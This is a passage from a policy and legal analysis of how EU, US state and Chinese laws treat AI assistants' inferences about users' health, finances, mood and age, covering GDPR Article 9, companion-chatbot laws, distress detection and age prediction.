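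The provider can ask users for explicit consent. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement* (2023) records that even a dominant company can obtain valid consent, though the company must prove that people gave it freely. But users also write about other people. Someone who asks how to care for a mother with dementia can't consent on her behalf, and the Court applied the ban in both the Meta and pharmacy cases regardless of whom the information concerned. Read strictly, Article 9 has no obvious exception for this ordinary use of an assistant.

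Users can notice a breach if the assistant states its inference or saves it in a memory they can open, and the GDPR lets them ask what data a company holds about them. Under the pharmacy ruling, national law may also allow a company's competitors to sue over GDPR breaches. An inference that exists only in a model's activations is much harder to detect. Article 9 covers it in principle, because analysing a message is a form of processing, but the activations normally disappear after the reply, so the company has nothing to give a user who asks for their data.

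### An exception for leftover data

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to relax Article 9 for AI by adding an exception, Article 9(2)(k), for processing in the context of developing and operating an AI system or model. A leaked draft had gone further. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposals to Reform Data and AI Laws*, it would have limited special-category data to data that directly reveal a sensitive fact, which would have undone the Lithuanian ruling. The published proposal dropped that change.

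The exception has conditions, which the Council of European Dentists (2026) quotes in part. Under the proposal, a company must first take measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing sensitive data. If it finds some anyway, it must remove them or, if that would take disproportionate effort, stop the system from using them in its outputs or disclosing them to others. Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and GDPR* calls such data "residual". A typical case would be a stray medical record in a huge set of web pages.

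These conditions fit training much better than conversation. When an assistant suggests a diabetes test, it uses the symptom to produce its output, and it would serve the user poorly if it didn't. The exception would therefore help a company that had trained its model on other people's medical details, but it probably wouldn't cover the chat itself, for which the provider would still need the user's consent.

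The proposal is not yet law. The EU's data protection authorities asked for a clearer scope in February 2026, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The Presidency of the Council of the EU suggested limiting the exception to "incidental and residual processing". Truth on the Market had recommended adopting the exception, but by June its article *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the governments' compromise for weakening the wider reform.

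The member states agreed their position on 21 October, as Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the result a "digital expropriation" of Europeans, although the vote only settled what the governments would argue for. Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the GDPR changes, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, and Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text. Until they do, Article 9 applies without the exception.

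### When inferring counts as collecting

The *Washington My Health My Data Act* (2023) addresses inference more explicitly than the GDPR does. It defines "collect" to include inferring and deriving. Its definition of health data covers information that a company extrapolates from non-health data, including by machine learning, to link a person with a health condition. A company may collect such data only with consent or as far as necessary to provide something the person has requested. Accepting general terms of use doesn't count as consent.

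*Protecting Washingtonians' Personal Health Data and Privacy* (2025), guidance from the Washington State Attorney General's Office, gives the example of a retailer that assigned shoppers a "pregnancy prediction score" based on what they bought. The score is health data, although the shopping list was not. The purchases would have stayed outside the act if the retailer had never processed them to identify its customers' health status.

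Washington therefore makes the company's aim part of the test again, whereas the Court of Justice disregards it. A shop that scores its customers for pregnancy is plainly trying to identify something about their health, but a model that registers signs of depression while correcting a letter probably isn't covered unless the product records or uses the result.

The thirsty user has a stronger claim because the act lists symptoms as health data. If the user asked what might be wrong, the provider doesn't need separate consent to use the symptom, because the answer requires it. But the provider would need consent to save "possible diabetes" and use it to choose advertisements. Users can also demand access to their health data and have it deleted, even from backups. The attorney general and private individuals can both sue violators.

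The act doesn't protect people acting in an employment context, so it doesn't help someone whose AI assistant at work infers that they are ill. It also exempts personal information governed by the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

### Must an inference be reasonable?

Consent doesn't make a conclusion any sounder. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that data protection law gives people much more control over the data they provide than over what companies conclude from that data. In a 2014 case about Dutch residence permits, for instance, the Court of Justice held that an official's legal analysis of an application was not itself personal data, so the applicant had no right to see it under data protection law.

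Wachter and Mittelstadt proposed a new right for "high-risk" inferences, which are intrusive or damaging to someone's reputation, hard to verify, and used for important decisions. Before drawing one, a company would have to explain:

- why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference
- why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the decision
- whether the data and method are accurate and statistically reliable

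The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

Reliability alone would not be enough. Merchant and colleagues found a link between religious language and diabetes, but even if an insurer could prove that the pattern held among its customers, it would struggle to justify raising someone's premium because they pray.

Whether an inference is reasonable also depends on how it is used. Even if most of a model's flags for a rare illness are wrong, a flag may be a good reason to suggest a blood test, but it is a bad reason to refuse someone insurance.

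Limiting the right to important decisions answers most of the objection that the provider of a general assistant can't justify in advance every inference its model might make. The bank or landlord who relies on the output would normally have to justify doing so. The limit also excludes the consoling reply and the diabetes suggestion, since no organisation acts on either. A landlord probably couldn't show that a chatbot's assessment of a tenant is statistically reliable, but that seems a good reason to stop the landlord from relying on it rather than to abandon the requirement.

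Companies would also claim trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did. A regulator could examine the justification in confidence, but the applicant would then have to trust the regulator's judgement.

### Purpose limits that follow the model

Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a company that collects personal data for one purpose generally can't use it for an incompatible one. Rainer Mühlhoff and Hannah Ruschemeier argue in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (2025) that model training undermines this principle. Suppose patients agree to research on depression, and researchers train a model on the patients' anonymised records. If the model contains no personal data, the principle no longer restricts it, and its owner could sell it to insurers to assess people who were never patients.

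Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier would require anyone who trains a model to define its purpose, and would forbid its use for any other purpose. The AI Act, by contrast, lets a customer change a system's purpose but then gives the customer a provider's duties.

Limiting a model to its original purpose works well for the depression model, which has an identifiable one, but badly for a general model. If the stated purpose is "any lawful task", the limit excludes nothing that is now legal, while a short list of permitted tasks would rule out most of what people do with assistants. Lawmakers could instead list forbidden purposes, such as screening tenants, and bind everyone who uses the model. That would close the gap left by a provider like Cedar, whose exclusions don't stop anyone else. But the ban would still be very hard to enforce against a landlord with a downloaded copy, and it would not cover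 an inference that a model makes while doing a permitted task.

The GDPR may also restrict some models already. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, said in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous.

### Exploiting someone's situation

The ban in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act can depend on a system's effect instead of its objective. It covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, with "the objective, or the ..." of materially distorting someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Under recital 29, the provider or deployer need not have intended the harm.

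The ban might apply if an assistant inferred that a user was short of money and used their desperation to push them into a debt they couldn't repay. It doesn't depend on the company having recorded an inference. If a system learned by trial and error that people who write in a certain way accept worse loans, it could exploit their poverty without labelling anyone as poor.

But the ban is narrow. The recital gives extreme poverty as an example of a vulnerable situation, so a user overdrawn for one month may not qualify. Ordinary lawful advertising is also not in itself banned. An authority must link the system to a material change in behaviour and to significant harm. It can act before the harm occurs if the harm is reasonably likely, but it may need the company's records to show a pattern, because each user sees only their own conversation.

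One benefit of these limits is that a provider needn't stop its assistant from consoling someone who has missed work or suggesting a blood test, because doing so responds to a vulnerability without exploiting it.

### Colorado's narrower law on decisions

A law can also apply when someone uses an AI output to make a decision about a person. The GDPR does this for solely automated decisions, as the SCHUFA ruling illustrates. Colorado's 2024 AI Act took a broader approach and required risk programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination.

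That act never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the act was due to start (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026). *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (Levi and Ghaemmaghami, 2026) attributes the change to complaints from the federal government and industry. The bill's sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, conceded, "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time" (CBS News, *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026).

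The new law covers technology that processes personal data and produces outputs, such as predictions or recommendations, that "materially influence" consequential decisions. These include decisions about housing, lending, insurance, employment and health care, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Colorado Rewrites Its AI Law Before It Takes Effect* (2026). The new law drops the earlier law's duty of care, risk programmes and impact assessments, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) explains. Instead, people receive notices, disclosures after an adverse outcome and limited rights.

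The Colorado law takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. The state attorney general must adopt rules on the disclosures by the same date, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces the Colorado AI Act* (2026).

A landlord in Denver who rejects an applicant because an AI assistant's answer suggested they might not be able to pay the rent appears to have made the kind of decision the law covers. Coverage depends on how the landlord used the answer, not on whether the provider advertised tenant screening. It also shouldn't matter whether the answer was a score or just a comment that the applicant's income "looks shaky".

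The 2024 act would have required some companies to look for discrimination before anyone was refused a flat, whereas its replacement mainly helps people find out afterwards that AI was involved. Even this depends on the landlord's honesty, because an applicant who receives no notice has little reason to suspect that a chatbot read their bank statement.

### The same conversation under four triggers

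The table applies each trigger to the user at home who uploads a bank statement and mentions missing work and being constantly thirsty. The assistant replies gently, calls a loan unwise and suggests a diabetes test.

| Trigger | Covers this conversation? | Who can detect a breach? | Acts before harm? | Inference never stated or stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | No, if the provider sells only everyday help and excludes regulated uses | Authorities, from documents and advertising | Yes | Ignored unless the provider intended it |
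| Capability | Yes, if the rule tests for these abilities | Whoever runs the tests | Yes | Missed if the tests score only stated answers |
| Inference | Diabetes suggestion, yes; mood and finances, mostly no | Users, if the assistant states or saves it | Yes, if consent comes first | Covered by the GDPR in principle, but hard to prove |
| Effect | No, unless the assistant exploits the user | People who receive a notice; authorities with access to records | Sometimes | Covered if it changes the outcome |

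If the user sends the same bank statement to a landlord, who asks an assistant about it and then refuses to rent them the flat, a decision-based law becomes much more useful. A rule on sensitive inferences may still not cover the refusal, because creditworthiness isn't special-category data.

Regulators could also test for effects without knowing what a model has inferred. Using matched pairs like those of Yan and colleagues, they could give a lender's assistant applications that differ only in signs of illness, such as payments to a clinic, and check whether its recommendations change. They could do this before the lender starts using the assistant.

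The regulator would need to test many matched pairs, because irrelevant details can also change the answer, as Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues found with salary advice. These tests could show that an assistant tends to penalise signs of illness, but a single rejected applicant would find it much harder to prove that the lender refused them for that reason.

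## What happens when the law also requires models to detect distress or age?

In some places, a provider would break the law by building an assistant that learns nothing about its users' health, mood or age, even if it did so to avoid legal trouble over inferences. California and New York require some chatbots to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts, and China requires companion services to identify users who are in danger. From January 2027, New York will also require many chatbot providers to find out whether a user is a child.

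### What counts as a companion

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot largely by what it can do. The definition covers an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service or productivity, video game characters that can discuss only the game, and simple voice-operated speakers.

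A general assistant with memory seems to fit this definition, because people use it for much more than productivity. A provider could reply that legislators had other products in mind, since the California Legislature's analysis of the bill contrasts ChatGPT and Gemini with Replika and Character.ai, which their makers explicitly market as companions. That argument looks weak because the enacted definition doesn't mention marketing.

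An operator may let a companion chatbot talk to users only if the operator has a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts, the chatbot must refer them to a crisis service. To do this, it has to recognise that a user needs a referral, although the law doesn't explicitly require operators to scan conversations. Operators must also use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". Anyone harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

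New York's companion law, in force since 5 November 2025, is closer to a purpose test. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines an AI companion as a system "designed to simulate" a sustained human-like relationship by remembering earlier sessions, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. Companion operators must make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service, according to the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025).

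The definition appears to require all three features, so a provider could escape it by stopping its chatbot from asking unprompted questions about feelings. The provider would then have no duty under this law to detect suicidal thoughts, even if users confided in the chatbot as much as before. California's capability test avoids that problem but covers far more products.

### Twelve hours of memory

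New York's governor signed a second law on 28 October 2026, as Levy (2026) reported in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026) covers any generative AI system that provides "ongoing, adaptive responses" in ordinary language, which describes every general assistant. It exempts tools for efficiency, research or technical help only if they are "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". Written exclusions would satisfy paragraph 12 of the European Commission's draft guidelines, but they wouldn't qualify a system for this exemption.

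The law bans twelve kinds of feature for users under 18, and two of the bans restrict inference. A chatbot may not bring up a minor's emotions except in direct response to what the minor wrote. It also may not use information about a minor's health, well-being or personal life that it acquired in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before.

These bans are hard to reconcile with the older duty, which the new law expressly leaves in place. Suppose a 15-year-old tells a companion chatbot on Monday about wanting to self-harm, and on Tuesday asks it for help with an essay about loneliness. The operator must make reasonable efforts to detect the danger on Monday, but the chatbot is not allowed to use what the student said when it helps with the essay, although a teacher who had heard the same thing would remember it. Even asking whether the student is all right might be illegal.

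Legislators had a good reason for the bans, because memory and unprompted concern are also how a lonely child becomes attached to an AI companion. But neither ban has an exception for safety. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that the law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

### What China's final text kept

China's rules on human-like interactive services took effect on 15 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they apply to services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide ongoing emotional interaction. Work assistants, question-answering tools and educational services are exempt if they don't provide that kind of interaction.

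The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft required providers to be able to recognise a user's state, and to assess the user's emotions and degree of dependence. It also required a human to take over the conversation if a user announced a suicide attempt. The final text, which the law firm City-Yuwa translated into Japanese, contains neither requirement.

The practical difference is probably small. Providers must still promptly identify safety risks that users face, and must be able to warn about excessive dependence. Several other duties begin when a provider "discovers" something:

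- If a user shows extreme emotional swings, the service must respond with calming content and encourage them to seek help.
- If a user's life is clearly in danger, the provider must intervene and contact their guardian or emergency contact. The same applies if the user is suffering a major financial loss.
- If a user shows signs of dependence, the service must remind them, for example in a pop-up, that they are talking to AI.

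A provider that never looked would find it difficult to argue that it had discovered nothing, because its safety assessment must cover how it identifies users in extreme situations. The provider must complete this assessment before launch, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, described the rules simply as requiring platforms to detect emotional distress.

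The duty about financial loss may require a companion service in China to infer a user's financial situation as well as their mood, for instance when someone describes sending their savings to a stranger. The rules themselves allow fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and the authorities can also order a provider to shut the service down.

### How many users show signs of distress?

In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated how often three kinds of distress appeared in ChatGPT.

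| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

That is about 700 of every million weekly users with signs of psychosis or mania and 1,500 in each of the other groups, with some people in more than one. OpenAI got these figures by writing detailed descriptions of each kind of conversation, having outside experts review its definitions, and estimating how common such conversations were in real use.

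The estimates are rough, and OpenAI warned that they might change materially as its methods improved. It acknowledged that its system has to tolerate some false alarms to find enough real cases, but gave no error rates. A detector that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unaffected users would add about 1,000 people per million, more than the whole estimate for psychosis and mania. The figures also count signs in conversations, not diagnoses.

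OpenAI reported 71% to 77% agreement between clinicians on whether the model's replies were desirable. This doesn't measure how accurately anyone detected distress, but it suggests that if a law required an "appropriate" reply, even professionals could disagree about what qualifies.

These figures are now more than a year old. From July 2027, California will require operators to report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots made, which will allow some comparison between companies. According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required a count of the interactions in which an operator detected suicidal thoughts. Referrals are easier to count but harder to interpret, because a company that shows a helpline number after every sad message will report more of them than one that misses most of its users' crises.

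### Guessing who is a child

California's companion law gives extra protection to users whom the operator "knows" to be minors, such as a reminder to take a break every three hours. This gives operators little reason to find out users' ages. New York's new law requires providers to check that users are adults before offering them the banned features, and a user's own word isn't enough. Providers must offer more than one way to check, including one that either needs no government identification or lets the user stay anonymous.

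OpenAI had already begun to estimate users' ages from their behaviour in January 2026. Its *Our approach to age prediction* lists signals such as account age, the user's stated age and the times of day when they are active, and its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* adds the general topics that people discuss. In August, the company began moving every user it could identify as under 18 to a restricted version of ChatGPT, as Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT for Teens*.

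The system misjudges age in both directions. It classified minors as adults about 12% of the time, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Keegan summarised in *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI*. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were given restrictions meant for teenagers. OpenAI acknowledges that the system is imperfect, but its help page gives no error rates.

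Suppose 100,000 of a million users are minors, and the system mistakes 12% of them for adults and 5% of adults for minors. (The 5% is invented.) It would treat 12,000 minors as adults and 45,000 adults as minors, so about a third of the people in the teenage version would be adults.

An adult wrongly classed as a minor can correct the mistake by sending a selfie or an identity document to Persona, a company that checks ages for OpenAI. Persona deletes the image within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and it stops predicting that person's age. Even so, the user has to hand over more sensitive data to correct a guess they never asked for. People whose habits don't match their age will have to do this most often.

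### Should a safety purpose excuse the inference?

The argument for detecting distress is that a chatbot's reply will affect a suicidal person whether or not anyone has classified them as suicidal. Research on Claude's emotion vectors also suggests that a model may represent a user's desperation even if detection is banned, so a ban might only prevent the provider from using that information to help.

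Better detection also seems to improve replies. On more than 1,000 difficult test conversations about self-harm and suicide, OpenAI's automated grading found that 91% of an updated GPT-5's replies met the company's standard, up from 77%. Clinicians who compared replies in similar conversations found 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from GPT-4o. OpenAI ran these tests itself, and the update changed how the model responds as well as its ability to notice distress, so the results don't isolate the benefit of detection.

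The privacy argument is that finding 1,500 people in a million means examining what all million write. Many people confide in a chatbot because no other person will find out. If they expect it to report them, some will say less, and others will move to a downloaded model with no safeguards. A parental alert can also endanger a child if the parent is causing the distress.

Much depends on what happens after a flag. Taking OpenAI's estimate as the true number, a detector might perform as follows on a million users (the accuracy figures are hypothetical):

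| Setting | At-risk users found | At-risk users missed | Others wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: finds 90%, clears 99% of others | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 |
| Cautious: finds 60%, clears 99.9% of others | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 |

The sensitive setting is reasonable if the only result is a gentler reply and a helpline number, which do little harm to a wrongly flagged user. It would be a poor choice if each flag led to a call to the user's family, because nearly 10,000 of those calls would be mistaken. The cautious setting leads to fewer mistaken calls but misses 600 people.

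OpenAI's alerts to parents may err on the cautious side. In the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no alert arrived. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) reports that some of these conversations lasted an hour. The institute belongs to a group that campaigns for children's safety, and so few accounts can't establish an error rate. But the messages were explicit, so the alerts didn't fail because the hints were too subtle to interpret.

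A safety purpose should therefore excuse an inference that only affects the model's reply. Contacting someone else needs a stronger justification, such as immediate danger or the user's earlier agreement. OpenAI's *Update on mental health related work* announces a trusted contact feature that gets this agreement by letting adults choose in advance who will be notified.

European law doesn't make this distinction. The AI Act's emotion rules apply only to systems that use biometric data, so they may cover a classifier that detects despair or suicidal intent in a voice, but not one that analyses typed messages. The safety exception only lifts the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education, so the voice classifier would still be high-risk. A provider could avoid this by analysing a transcript instead, but would then miss crying and long silences.

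The high-risk duties for voice detectors include testing for accuracy and planning for human oversight, which a suicide detector needs whether it analyzes voice or text. It would make more sense to extend these two requirements to text detectors than to exempt voice detectors from the duties.

Data protection law covers both kinds, since a sign of suicidal intent is health data. The GDPR's exception for protecting someone's life applies only if they are physically or legally unable to consent, and most people typing to a chatbot are able to. Another exception covers substantial public interest but needs a basis in EU or national law, so a duty under Californian law wouldn't count. If European legislators want companion chatbots to detect suicidal users who haven't given explicit consent, they will probably have to write that duty themselves. They would also have to reconcile it with any conflicting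 rules, which American states have yet to do. Illinois, for example, forbids therapists to let AI detect their clients' emotions.

### What may happen to the result afterwards

A flag for emotional dependence identifies the users whom a company could most easily keep online. The company could use it to remind them to take a break, or to send them affectionate notifications when they are inactive. The laws that require detection differ in how well they guard against the second use.

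| Rule | What the provider must recognise | Specific limit on reuse |
|---|---|---|
| California, companion law | Expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm | No personal information in the yearly report |
| New York, companion law | The same | None in the detection duty |
| New York, law on minors | Whether the user is under 18, if it offers the banned features | Age checks only, then immediate deletion |
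| China | Danger to life, extreme emotion, major financial loss, dependence and minors | Consent or another legal basis needed to share chats or train models on sensitive ones |

New York protects age data most strictly, but its deletion rule covers only information collected to check someone's age. A provider that predicts age from chat histories can probably keep those histories, because it collected them for another reason. China forbids providers from making user dependence a goal of the service, but its data rules don't expressly stop a provider from using its own distress flags to choose advertisements.

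A complete ban on using distress or age flags in advertising would go too far. OpenAI shows no advertisements to users it predicts are under 18, and a company might sensibly stop showing loan offers to someone in a crisis. The law could let a provider use a flag to withhold an advertisement, but not to select one, set a price or prolong a conversation. It should also keep flags away from insurers, lenders and employers.

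How long to store distress flags is harder to settle. Immediate deletion protects users best, but risk can build up over weeks, and a bereaved family that sues needs evidence of what the provider knew. As a compromise, providers could keep the flags for a short fixed period, separate from the assistant's ordinary memory, and open them only for the user's safety, a complaint or a court case. Regulators wouldn't need those records for routine checks, because they could use test accounts, as the Youth AI Safety Institute did.

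A separate safety record would also resolve most of the conflict in New York. The chatbot could delete what a child said about friends and family but still have a record the next day that the child had talked about self-harm. The new law lets the state's attorney general write rules for applying it, but it is doubtful that those rules could create an exception the legislature left out.
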